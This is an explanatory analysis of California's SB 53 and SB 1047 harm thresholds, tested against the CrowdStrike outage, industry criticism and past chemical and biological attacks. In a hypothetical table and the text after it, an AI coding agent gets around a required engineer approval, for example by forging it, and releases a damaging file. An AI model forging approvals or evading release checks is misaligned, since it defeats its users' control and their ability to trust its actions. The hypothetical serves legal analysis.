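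### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new methods of attack, and Falcon compares them with activity on the computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of one type of description, which had 21 fields, and Falcon, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first few files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The July 19 file required a real comparison in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from beyond the end of its data and crashed Windows.

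An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also written to handle 21 values. CrowdStrike then sent the file to customers everywhere at once, without trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not download a repair. Technicians had to go to each one, which took some organisations days. By July 29 about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

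The 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, large banks and government agencies had computer problems, and some factories and ports briefly shut down.

### What the outage cost

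The best-known estimate of the losses, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against digital outages. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (Parametrix, 2024) covers only direct losses to the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which monitors the service status of about 6,000 technology businesses, judged that the outage had disrupted a quarter of the 500 companies. It estimated their losses with its own financial model but did not publish the formula.

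Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) attributes $1.94 billion of that loss to healthcare companies, $1.15 billion to banks and about $860 million to six airlines. The estimate came out five days after the outage, long before most companies could have added up their costs. It leaves out smaller companies, most of the world outside the United States, and knock-on effects, so the full cost was probably higher. Neowin, a technology news site, gave a worldwide figure of $15 billion.

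Estimates of insured losses are much lower. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10 to 20 percent of its estimated total loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, based on the usual share in past studies. Fortune (2024) reported estimates of $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analytics firm CyberCube. Large companies typically bear the first part of a loss and buy policies with low limits, so insured losses don't measure the full harm the outage did.

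Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and estimated that it lost $550 million in revenue and extra costs, though it saved $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo. The net loss of $500 million is more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines. Either Delta fared much worse than its competitors or Parametrix underestimated the airlines' losses.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. The following May, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Georgia law to limit any damages to a few million dollars, 2LT reports. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its financial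 report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, which mentions no ruling on how much Delta lost.

### Whether anyone was hurt

The best evidence on hospitals comes from Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), who were already scanning hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware attacks. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, they reported disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were used directly in patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans and medical records. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two days.

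The researchers had no data on what happened to patients. A scan can show that a records system stopped responding, but not whether the nurses had printed copies. Nobody seems to have published a count of patients the outage harmed.

One death or serious injury for every 15 disrupted hospitals would have crossed the casualty threshold. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be hard to rule out, because a death after a delayed scan may look like any other death. Tully and colleagues cite earlier research that linked a ransomware attack to cardiac arrest outcomes at untargeted neighbouring hospitals.

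### The outage under SB 53

| Requirement in SB 53 | Did the outage meet it? |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or | Unknown |
| More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Uncertain |
| A single incident | Yes |
| A material contribution from a frontier developer's work on, or use of, a frontier model | No |
| A listed pathway | No |

The single-incident requirement is easy to meet, because CrowdStrike released one file and all the crashes followed from it.

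The property requirement is harder. The outage did not damage the hardware, but SB 53 also covers intangible property, which should include software. A computer that will not start is arguably damaged until somebody fixes it, and the amount of damage would then be the cost of the repair.

A billion dollars spread over 8.5 million computers is about $118 each. If a technician's time cost $60 an hour, two-hour repairs would come to $1.02 billion, just over the threshold, and one-hour repairs would come to $510 million. Many machines probably needed only a few minutes of work, so the repairs may well have cost less than $1 billion.

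The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes most of the $5.4 billion as lost revenue and increased expenses. Insurers usually call such losses "business interruption" and treat them separately from property damage. United Airlines made a claim of this kind, and its insurer has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*).

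A court interpreting SB 53 could make the same distinction. CrowdStrike relied on a similar one in the Delta case, arguing that Georgia law does not let a customer recover purely economic losses by suing for negligence. The drafters dropped the phrase "rights in money or property", which also favours a narrow reading.

The best argument on the other side is that money is property whether or not the text mentions it. An airline that spent $100 million on hotel rooms and overtime no longer has that money. The argument is stronger for extra expenses than for lost revenue, because the airline never owned the fares that passengers would have paid.

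The other two requirements clearly rule out the outage. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the matching rules in the file, and the company describes such files as separate from the AI in Falcon. Even an error by that AI would not have counted, because a specialised attack detector is not a frontier model. The outage also involved no weapon, no listed crime and no model evading control. SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", but the word normally implies intent to break in or do harm.

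### The outage under SB 1047

SB 1047's damage threshold would have been much easier to cross. The $500 million was not limited to property damage, so lost revenue would probably have counted. Delta's claim alone would have been enough. A 2024 TechCrunch article, *California's legislature just passed AI bill SB 1047*, compared the bill's $500 million threshold with the outage's $5 billion cost.

That comparison covers only the size of the harm. SB 1047 also required a sufficiently large AI model to have caused or materially enabled the harm, so the outage would not have counted under that bill either.

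### Changing one fact at a time

If a frontier model had played a part in an equally costly crash, whether the outage counted would depend on what the model did and who was in charge of it.

| What changes | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI coding agent writes the file and engineers release it | No | Perhaps |
| The agent releases the file itself, as the company allows | No | Perhaps |
| The agent gets around a rule that an engineer must approve the release | Yes, if property damage exceeds $1 billion | Probably |
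| An attacker directs a model step by step to cause the crash | No | Yes |
| An attacker gives a model one instruction and leaves it to work | Probably, if property damage exceeds $1 billion | Yes |

If an agent had written the file, it would have contributed materially to the crash, even though the miscount in the engineers' code had been there for months. But SB 53 would still exclude the outage, because the agent would have caused it by mistake and without evading anyone's control. Under SB 1047, the harm might have counted through the catch-all. Delta's allegation of gross negligence would not have satisfied that bill's pathway for crimes, because a company can be liable for gross negligence in a civil case without committing a crime.

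If the agent released the file by itself, it would be acting without human oversight, but a badly tested update is still neither a cyberattack nor one of SB 53's four crimes.

The result changes if CrowdStrike requires an engineer's approval and the agent gets around the requirement, for example by forging the approval. CrowdStrike is the model's user, so the agent has evaded its user's control, even if its only goal was to finish its task. The case is less clear if the agent is technically able to release files but ignores a written instruction to ask first. A lawyer could call this evasion, while the model's developer could call it a failure to follow instructions.

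In some circumstances, the model's developer, not CrowdStrike, would have to report such an incident to the state. Deceiving a customer would not trigger SB 53's reporting rule on deception, but a single injury would make the outage a reportable loss of control. If nobody was injured, the duty to report would depend on whether the property damage exceeded $1 billion. The developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, so it might have to estimate the damage before the repair costs were known.

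An attacker who asks a model for code, tests it and sends it out is supervising the model, so SB 53 excludes the attack. SB 1047 would have covered it if the model's instructions were precise enough, because hospitals and airlines are surely critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act might also cover it, if the code counts as a "cyber weapon". Erasing the computers' data as well as crashing them would make it easier to show more than $1 billion in property damage, but SB 53 would still exclude the attack.

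Industry critics can fairly cite the outage as evidence that an ordinary software error can cost more than $1 billion. But the outage doesn't show that SB 53 treats such errors as catastrophes, because the same error would count only if a model had also evaded someone's control. Safety advocates can point out that an attacker who supervised a model could use it to cause the same crash on purpose, and the harm wouldn't count under SB 53.

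After the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a developer that sells coding agents to software companies can hardly call an outage on this scale unforeseeable. If it thinks there is a material risk that an agent will get around a customer's release checks and cause more than $1 billion in property damage, its safety plan has to address that risk.

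## Do the thresholds take in ordinary accidents, as industry critics say?

Ordinary accidents can exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 counts the harm only if a frontier model contributed to it through a listed pathway, and very few accidents would qualify. Industry critics of the California bills rarely, if ever, argued in print that the thresholds were too low. Most objected that the bills made developers responsible for what other people did with their models, or that lawmakers had singled out AI.

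### What the critics said

The idea that the bills would catch everyday accidents comes partly from an example of a self-driving car that kills someone in a crash. In online arguments over SB 1047, people credited the example to Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), but it seems to survive only in other people's retellings. Casado does not use it in Sriram's *EP 85*, a long podcast interview with a colleague from August 2024. He argues there that nobody has shown AI to be riskier than other software on a network, that existing software rules already cover it, and that unclear liability would discourage companies from publishing open models.

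Other critics use comparisons with cars to argue about blame. Another a16z partner, Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a coalition of business groups asked legislators to imagine a similar rule requiring the designer of a powerful engine to guarantee that nobody could ever use it to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The designer would be automatically liable if somebody did, even if the engine had no defect.

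In eight statements against the two bills, neither a16z and its partners (four statements) nor business groups (four) complained that the harm figures were too low. When the critics called a number arbitrary, they meant one that determined which models a bill covered. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) objected to SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold and its computing threshold for modified models, both of which it expected many start-ups to reach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the bill was premature and duplicated federal work.

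The Consumer Technology Association (2025) told Newsom that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk was "vague and overly broad", but did not explain which part it meant. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, quoted the whole definition and objected to the phrase "materially contribute", which it thought was too broad and perhaps impossible to determine.

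The Alliance's letter, dated August 21, 2025, quotes a definition that already has a threshold of 50 people, so the drafters must have lowered it from 100 before then, not in the September 5 amendments. The Alliance looked for faults in that definition but did not object to the lower figure.

### Why a large accident is not enough

To show that the thresholds are too low, a critic must show that ordinary accidents often exceed them and that exceeding them is enough for the law to cover an accident. The first claim is true. Roughly 25 accidents a year worldwide kill more than 50 people.

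SB 53 does not take in ordinary accidents such as the bus crash and the CrowdStrike update, because its pathways exclude honest mistakes of any size. A self-driving car that killed one pedestrian would also fall below the thresholds.

The car example had more basis in SB 1047. That bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, but the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation that caused a death, an injury or property damage, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. The fine for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. For later violations, it could reach 30 percent. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill against its critics, describes a narrower power to sue once critical harm was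 imminent or had occurred. But the penalty clause did not require critical harm, so a violation that caused one death could in principle have led to a large fine.

The violation would still have had to cause the death. Suppose a company failed to test whether its model could help make a nerve agent, and a car running on the same model then hit a pedestrian. The missing test would be a violation, but it would not have caused the crash. The state would have a better case if the company had ignored a fault that could have made a whole fleet of cars crash at once, and the fault then killed one person. Even then, the bill would apply only if the model were large enough, and most driving systems are specialised and much smaller.

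The California Chamber of Commerce came closest to objecting about size when it complained that SB 1047 defined critical harm so broadly that it included automated phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people out of money or passwords. Most phishing is ordinary crime, but SB 1047 would have counted a campaign only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In 2024, the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from business email fraud, a close relative of phishing, across some 21,000 complaints. A single campaign that took $500 million would equal nearly a fifth of that total. The damage threshold would therefore have excluded the everyday cases that worried the Chamber.

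### Do developers answer for other people's acts?

The objection about blame is stronger. A general-purpose model, like an engine, can be used in almost anything, and its developer can't supervise every user. If the developer is responsible for any harm to which the model "materially" contributed, it may be held liable for crimes that other people chose to commit. The critics say the law doesn't treat the makers of other components this way.

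However, SB 53 does not make a developer pay for the harm. The phrase "materially contribute" helps determine which risks belong in a company's plan and which incidents it has to report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to publish the plan, breaks it, hides an incident or makes false statements about its risks. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the developer would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had published an adequate plan, followed it and reported the attack. A September 2025 interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, suggests that this switch from liability to disclosure is one reason SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047.

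SB 1047 did create liability, but less than some critics described. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Brookings points out that when critics made such claims, the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not require certainty. Legislators later changed the standard to reasonable care, which courts have applied to other businesses for centuries. The coalition's example of an engine designer who must give a guarantee and is liable without fault describes a much stricter law than the bill before the Assembly.

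Wiener's main reply was that developers already face this kind of liability. When the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked him about the complaint that the bill was like making engine makers liable for car accidents, he answered, "And they are," adding that this applies if a negligent engine design contributed to the crash. He also said that anyone harmed can sue under existing law, while only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. On a Lawfare podcast (2024), he called developers' existing liability "profoundly broader" than the bill's.

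A 2025 verdict against Tesla supports him. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot went through a flashing red light and a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 miles an hour, killing one person and severely injuring another. The jury put 67 percent of the blame on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. Tesla owed about $42.5 million of the $129 million in compensation, and punitive damages raised its total to $243 million. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in May 2026 that people injured by self-driving cars were still bringing such claims under state law, since Congress had not overridden it.

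The verdict only partly addresses the coalition's argument. The jury found Autopilot, a finished feature, to be defective, whereas the coalition's engine was a sound component that someone else misused. American courts generally don't hold the maker of a sound component liable for a dangerous finished product unless the maker played a substantial part in designing that product.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a model that gives a stranger expert help with a nerve agent is defective. Critics could say it isn't, because it does what its user asks, as a good engine does. Supporters of the bills could reply that it has a design fault, because the developer could have trained it to refuse. That reply is convincing where training a model to refuse is easy and effective. It is weaker for open models, because users can remove the safeguards. Brookings reports that committed people could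 remove them from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The developer's only reliable precaution might then be to keep the model closed, which is what a16z feared.

In its letter, a16z also disputed the claim that existing liability was broader than the bill's. Most people use software under a contract, and California courts often refuse to let a customer sue for negligence over purely financial losses that the contract covers. This is a fair point about lost revenue, and CrowdStrike made a similar one against Delta. The argument is much weaker when someone dies or when the victim is a bystander with no contract.

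Some people think Wiener asked too little of developers. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI argues for strict liability, under which the developer of a frontier system would pay for the harm it caused even if the developer had taken reasonable care. Wiener told Piper that he had rejected both that idea and a licensing requirement.

### What makers of other products have to report

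Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with rules aimed only at people who misuse models. The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 53 regulated a single technology instead of high-risk uses. But AI developers do not seem to be singled out, because makers of other products that can kill people have comparable duties. In the United States, makers of cars, medical devices and consumer goods all have to report dangers at or below the level of a single death.

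| Product | What the company has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and other light vehicles | Any claim or notice that blames a possible defect for a death or injury in the United States (deaths only, for makers of fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year) | Every quarter |
| Self-driving and driver-assistance systems | A crash in which someone died or went to hospital, among other triggers, if the system was on within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days |
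| Medical devices | Information reasonably suggesting that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days in some urgent cases |
| Consumer products | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours |
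| Frontier models, under SB 53 | A death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Congress ordered the quarterly reports on vehicles in 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres had killed more than 200 people, mostly in Ford Explorers. The deaths happened in separate crashes, so regulators were slow to see the pattern. A rule that applied only to crashes with more than 50 casualties would have missed all of them. At a California State Senate hearing on self-driving technology, a speaker said that Tesla had reported 59 deaths to the federal regulator. That total is above California's casualty threshold, but the reporting rules for cars apply whether or not deaths reach that number, in total or in a single crash.

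The medical device rule also covers more harms involving other people's acts than SB 53 does. It requires only that a device "may have" contributed to the harm, not that it did so "materially", and it expressly includes user mistakes. If a nurse enters the wrong dose into an infusion pump and the patient dies, the manufacturer may have to report the death even though the pump worked as designed. If a chatbot had recommended the fatal dose to the nurse, SB 53 would not require its developer to report the death unless somebody had lost control of the model or tampered with its weights.

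Companies must report hazards in consumer products even if nobody has been hurt. A company that learns its toaster could start a fire has to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, although it may take up to ten working days to investigate if it isn't sure.

The critics can still make the narrower complaint that these rules apply to products with a known use, and that the company that makes a word processor has no such duties. The a16z letter called regulation of developers "effectively non-existent" in the technology industry. That is roughly true of ordinary software, but software that diagnoses disease or flies an aircraft must meet strict federal rules. American law has mostly regulated software by its use, as the Alliance wanted SB 53 to do.

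Regulating AI by its use works well for a model that reads X-rays, because the hospital and the maker of the X-ray system know what they are using it for. The approach fails for weapons because nobody who wants help with a nerve agent will register as a high-risk user, and they may get that help from the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use to find recipes. The developer may be the only company able to prevent this. Lawmakers have regulated other hazards at the source for the same reason. Under federal rules, a site with more than 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia in one process generally has to analyse its worst possible leak and file a plan, whether it uses the gas for refrigeration or to make fertiliser.

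In its letter, a16z added that federal law already punishes people who make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws work mainly by deterrence, and some attackers expect to die or don't expect to be caught. The laws also don't require developers to check their models beforehand. Casado argued more persuasively in the podcast that lawmakers should have evidence that AI adds danger beyond that of existing software before they write new rules for it. He said four or five years of experience had produced none, but he was speaking about the models of August 2024, which could do far less than today's.

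### Uncertainty and the cost of compliance

The critics' best remaining point is that a developer cannot easily tell what the definition covers. The Business Software Alliance complained that it gave companies no measurable threshold for assessing a model. A company has to guess how many people might attempt an attack, how much harm they would do and how much the model would help them. One careful company could put the yearly chance of a chemical attack with more than 50 casualties at one in 100, while another, assessing the same model, could put it at one in 10,000. SB 53 does not specify whether either chance is "material", or how much help counts as a material contribution.

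Changing the figures would not solve this problem. If lawmakers raised the casualty threshold to 500, the two companies would still disagree about the attackers and how much the model would help them, which are the hardest parts to estimate. The critics may have left the number alone because it is the clearest part of the definition.

Uncertainty could also make the published plans less useful. In its letter on an early version of SB 1047, a16z predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk. It cited research on financial reports which found that, past a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. That version of the bill required developers to certify their risks under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also attacked that clause, and legislators later removed it. The incentive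 to list too much is weaker under SB 53, but a company still risks more by leaving out a danger than by including an unnecessary one.

The Alliance expected too many incident reports as well. The draft it reviewed made any unauthorised access to a model's weights reportable, so an employee who briefly gained access through a clerical error and changed nothing would have triggered a report to the state. In the final law, the drafters made such access reportable only if it leads to a death or injury. Besides narrowing the pathways and removing the audits, they raised the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, but they kept the phrase "materially contribute".

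These changes weaken the argument about cost. None of the critics estimated what compliance with SB 53 would cost. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to write a plan, so a company that spent $5 million a year on one would spend less than 1 percent of its revenue. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and a start-up that builds on someone else's model normally has none under SB 53.

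On cost, Wiener told Piper that SB 1047 would require developers to do the safety testing they all said they were already doing or intended to do. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting SB 53, saying the bill would formalise what it and other AI companies already did. One large company's support is limited evidence that the rules are cheap for everyone. Casado had argued in the podcast that if courts judged "best practices" by the company that spent most on safety, rivals with less money would suffer. He acknowledged his own interest at a conference later that year. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should not lead the debate.

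Chamber of Progress had a different complaint about SB 53. Albergotti quotes an analyst for the group who wrote that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That is accurate, but it is hard to write a law that satisfies both this complaint and the objection to SB 1047. Fining companies for harm may make them answer for what their users do, while fining them for missing documents can penalize a careful company that hasn't hurt anyone. Wiener chose documentation requirements after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included more liability.

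OpenAI was more worried about what SB 53 might become, and warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 began as a requirement to study the environmental effects of projects and became a common way to delay housing in court. The comparison is weak in one respect, because neighbours and rivals can sue under CEQA, while only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. But lawmakers have already started to build on California's definition. Illinois has attached independent audits to it, and the FRONTIER Act would let the federal government suspend a model. A company can cope with a vague definition by writing a longer plan, but that would not help if an official used the same definition to take its product off the market.

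## Which chemical, biological and radiological attacks fell below fifty deaths?

Six of the best-known chemical, biological and radiological attacks since 1984, all by terrorists or secret agents, killed fewer than 20 people each. Lawmakers wrote SB 53's weapons pathway with this kind of attack in mind, yet none of the six would reach the casualty threshold on deaths alone. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway would reach it with serious injuries included. The 2001 anthrax letters cost more than $1 billion, but most of that was probably not property damage.

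The table considers only the size of the harm.

| Attack | Deaths | Injuries | More than 50 dead? | More than 50 dead or seriously injured? | More than $1 billion in costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella poisonings, Oregon, 1984 | 0 | 751 ill, 45 of them in hospital | No | Probably not | No |
| Sarin, Matsumoto, 1994 | 8 | About 600 poisoned, 58 of them in hospital | No | Probably | No |
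| Sarin, Tokyo, 1995 | 14 | 54 severe and 984 moderate poisonings | No | Yes | No reliable estimate; little property damage |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 | 17 | No | No | Yes in all; probably not in property damage |
| Polonium, London, 2006 | 1 | No other confirmed radiation sickness | No | No | No |
| Nerve agent, Salisbury, 2018 | 1 | 4 seriously ill | No | No | No |

In Oregon, members of a religious commune poisoned restaurant customers to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack put 45 people in hospital, which is six short of the threshold if an injury counts as serious only when it requires a hospital stay. If several days of severe illness at home are enough, the attack might cross the threshold easily.

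The Matsumoto attack is harder to classify. The cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked a residential area of this Japanese city nine months before it attacked Tokyo. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) reports about 600 people poisoned, 58 admitted to hospital and 7 dead. An eighth victim died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma. The 8 dead and the other 57 patients make 65, but the attack passes the threshold only if at least 43 of those patients count as seriously injured. Some of them may have stayed only a night or two. Japan's compensation scheme for crime victims generally treats an injury as serious only if it requires a month's treatment and at least three days in hospital, according to Okayama Prefecture's *犯罪被害給付制度*.

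The London and Salisbury attackers were each trying to kill one man. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, died of polonium poisoning in London in 2006. British health officials tested more than 700 other people and found no one else with radiation sickness. The target in Salisbury was Sergei Skripal, another former Russian spy, who survived being poisoned with a nerve agent in March 2018. Newswav's *Novichok victim's family call for change as they criticise inquiry report* lists the other victims that month as his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey, who both survived. Four months later the nerve agent killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to Skripal, and made her partner seriously ill, bringing the number of people it harmed to five.

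In 1987 a radiation source from a disused clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, accidentally contaminated 249 people. Four died and about 28 had radiation burns, and officials screened more than 100,000 people. An attack with the same toll would have fallen well short of 51 casualties.

### Tokyo: 14 deaths, and between 54 and several thousand injuries

The death toll of the 1995 Tokyo subway sarin attack has risen slowly. *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005) gives 12 deaths. Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *オウム真理教について*, a short history of Aum Shinrikyo, gives 13, plus another victim who died in March 2020. SB 53 sets no time limit on deaths, so this victim would presumably count despite dying 25 years after the attack.

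Estimates of the number injured vary far more. Tokyo police received injury reports from 6,226 people, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020). Most had mild poisoning, and most of those people's symptoms reportedly passed within a month. The 2005 review classed 54 people as severely poisoned and 984 as moderately poisoned.

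The narrowest of these counts includes only the severe cases and the dead. The review does not make clear whether the 54 severe cases include the 12 people who died, so the total is between 54 and 66. That is enough for SB 53, though the lower figure is only three above the minimum of 51. It would not have met the bill's earlier threshold of more than 100, so on this count, the most famous chemical attack by terrorists qualifies only because the threshold was halved. Including the moderate cases brings the total above 1,000, which clears either threshold.

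According to *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, by Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, five victims arrived at one Tokyo hospital with their heart or breathing stopped, and three of them recovered. A court that took a still stricter view and required lasting harm might leave those three out, though most people would call their injuries serious. Leaving out a few such patients would bring the narrow count below 51.

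Psychological harm could raise the total. Sugiyama and colleagues analysed questionnaires that a support group gave survivors each year from 2000 to 2009. Of the 431 people who answered in the first year, about 35 percent, or roughly 150, scored high enough to suggest post-traumatic stress. If SB 53 covers grave psychological injury, which its text leaves open, these survivors alone might be enough to meet its threshold. The evidence is limited because survivors who were still unwell may have been more likely to attend the check-ups, and a questionnaire score is not a diagnosis.

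The damage threshold hardly matters here. The subway needed cleaning, but trains were running again by the next day.

### The anthrax letters: 22 cases and a bill of billions

The human toll of the anthrax letters is not seriously disputed. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* identified 22 cases, 11 inhaled and 11 of the skin. Five of the people with inhaled anthrax died. Even if every skin infection counted as a serious injury, the total would be less than half the casualty threshold.

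The money is harder to classify. In early 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) set out what the U.S. Postal Service expected to pay or lose:

| Item | Projected cost | Damage to, or loss of, property? |
|---|---|---|
| Treating workers, and testing and cleaning buildings | $60 million | In part |
| Protecting workers and starting to assess ways to protect the public | $1.2 billion | Probably not |
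| Revenue lost as people sent less mail | $2 billion | Probably not |

These items add up to almost $3.3 billion, well over the damage threshold if all of them count. But the protective measures were mainly meant to make later attacks less harmful, so they look more like precautions than damage. The lost revenue is the same kind of loss that made the CrowdStrike outage a doubtful case.

The first item was much too low. *Lessons from the Anthrax Attacks* (ASIS International, 2005) reports that cleaning postal buildings alone cost more than $200 million, and that one in Washington stayed shut for over a year. *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (Security Magazine, 2012) cites a later estimate by researchers at Concordia University in Montreal that the whole effort, which involved testing 26 buildings and decontaminating seven, cost $320 million, or roughly $580 million in today's money.

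A contaminated building is damaged in any ordinary sense, so the cost of making it safe should count. The case for counting the cost of testing buildings that turned out to be clean is weaker. Even with both included, the attack falls more than $400 million short of a billion dollars. The owners could add the value of the use they lost, arguing that a year without a building is a "loss of" property, but it would take a great deal of office and warehouse rent to close the gap.

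The single-incident requirement makes the case even harder, because the attacker posted the letters in at least two batches, about three weeks apart. The wider wording of the July 2025 draft would have covered all the batches together.

### How often such attacks have killed more than fifty people

Two databases of attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups give a rough answer. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, found 565 events between 1990 and 2020, which killed 980 people in all. They do not report how many events killed more than 50 people, but there were at most 19, or about 3 percent, because 20 such events would have killed at least 1,020.

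The 123 biological events killed 19 people in total, so none killed more than 50. The 57 radiological events killed nobody and injured 50 people. Even if they had been a single incident and every injury serious, it would have fallen one casualty short of SB 53's threshold. Chemical events caused 965 deaths, nearly all of those recorded.

*Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) uses the Global Terrorism Database to list the deadliest attack for each type of chemical. Three of those attacks killed more than 50 people: 200 with an unidentified chemical, 65 with tear gas and 60 with nerve gas. That would mean at least 3 of 353 attacks, or just under 1 percent, killed more than 50. The paper's figures call for some caution, because its text gives a total of only 44 deaths for all 353 attacks, which contradicts its own list.

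The databases also differ on Tokyo. Castro-Delgado and colleagues list a nerve-gas attack with 5,500 injuries, which must be the subway attack. The figures from Tin and colleagues imply fewer than 1,900 injuries across all 40 events in Japan. Anyone who wanted to count past attacks by deaths and serious injuries together would first have to resolve discrepancies this large.

Perhaps 1 to 3 percent of recorded events killed more than 50 people. The share is probably higher among attacks that were carried out, because Tin and colleagues' database also includes plots and threats.

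Neither database covers attacks by governments, some of which were far deadlier. Iraq's chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed several thousand people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites records showing that Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, and reports that one outbreak killed an estimated 30,000 people. SB 53 does not exclude attacks by foreign states, so a developer can't ignore them.

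### Why a low toll does not settle the question

Under SB 53, the test is whether a risk of more than 50 casualties is foreseeable and material. The toll of a past attack is only one of many that the same act could have caused. For example, a man who fires a rifle into a crowd and hits one person has still created a foreseeable risk of killing several.

The attackers in Salisbury left unused nerve agent behind in the city, and one person died. Lord Hughes chaired the inquiry and wrote its report (Hughes 2025, *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report*). Hello Rayo's *Novichok inquiry* quotes him as saying that the risk to people other than Skripal was "entirely foreseeable", and its headline refers to an "uncountable number" of possible deaths. Hughes was judging the attackers' conduct, not applying a statute about AI, but foreseeability works in much the same way in both cases.

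We should also expect most death tolls to be small even if very large ones are possible. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use earlier terrorism research suggesting that an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. On that pattern, half of all fatal attacks would kill three people or fewer, and about one in seven would kill more than 50. Even if the danger were as great as the pattern implies, there would be about a 22 percent chance that ten fatal attacks in a row would each kill 50 people or fewer.

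The one-in-seven figure is probably too high for deaths alone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie illustrate the pattern with Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, whose toll passed 1,000 only if the injured are counted, and they call their extrapolation "naive". The general point holds even if the figure is much lower. When most of the expected harm comes from a few extreme cases, a short record will usually contain none of them.

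Several of these attacks were not attempts at mass murder. The Oregon group wanted to make people too ill to vote, and some of the anthrax letters included an instruction to take penicillin. A record that includes such attacks is weak evidence of what a group trying to kill thousands would achieve.

### What the record is still good for

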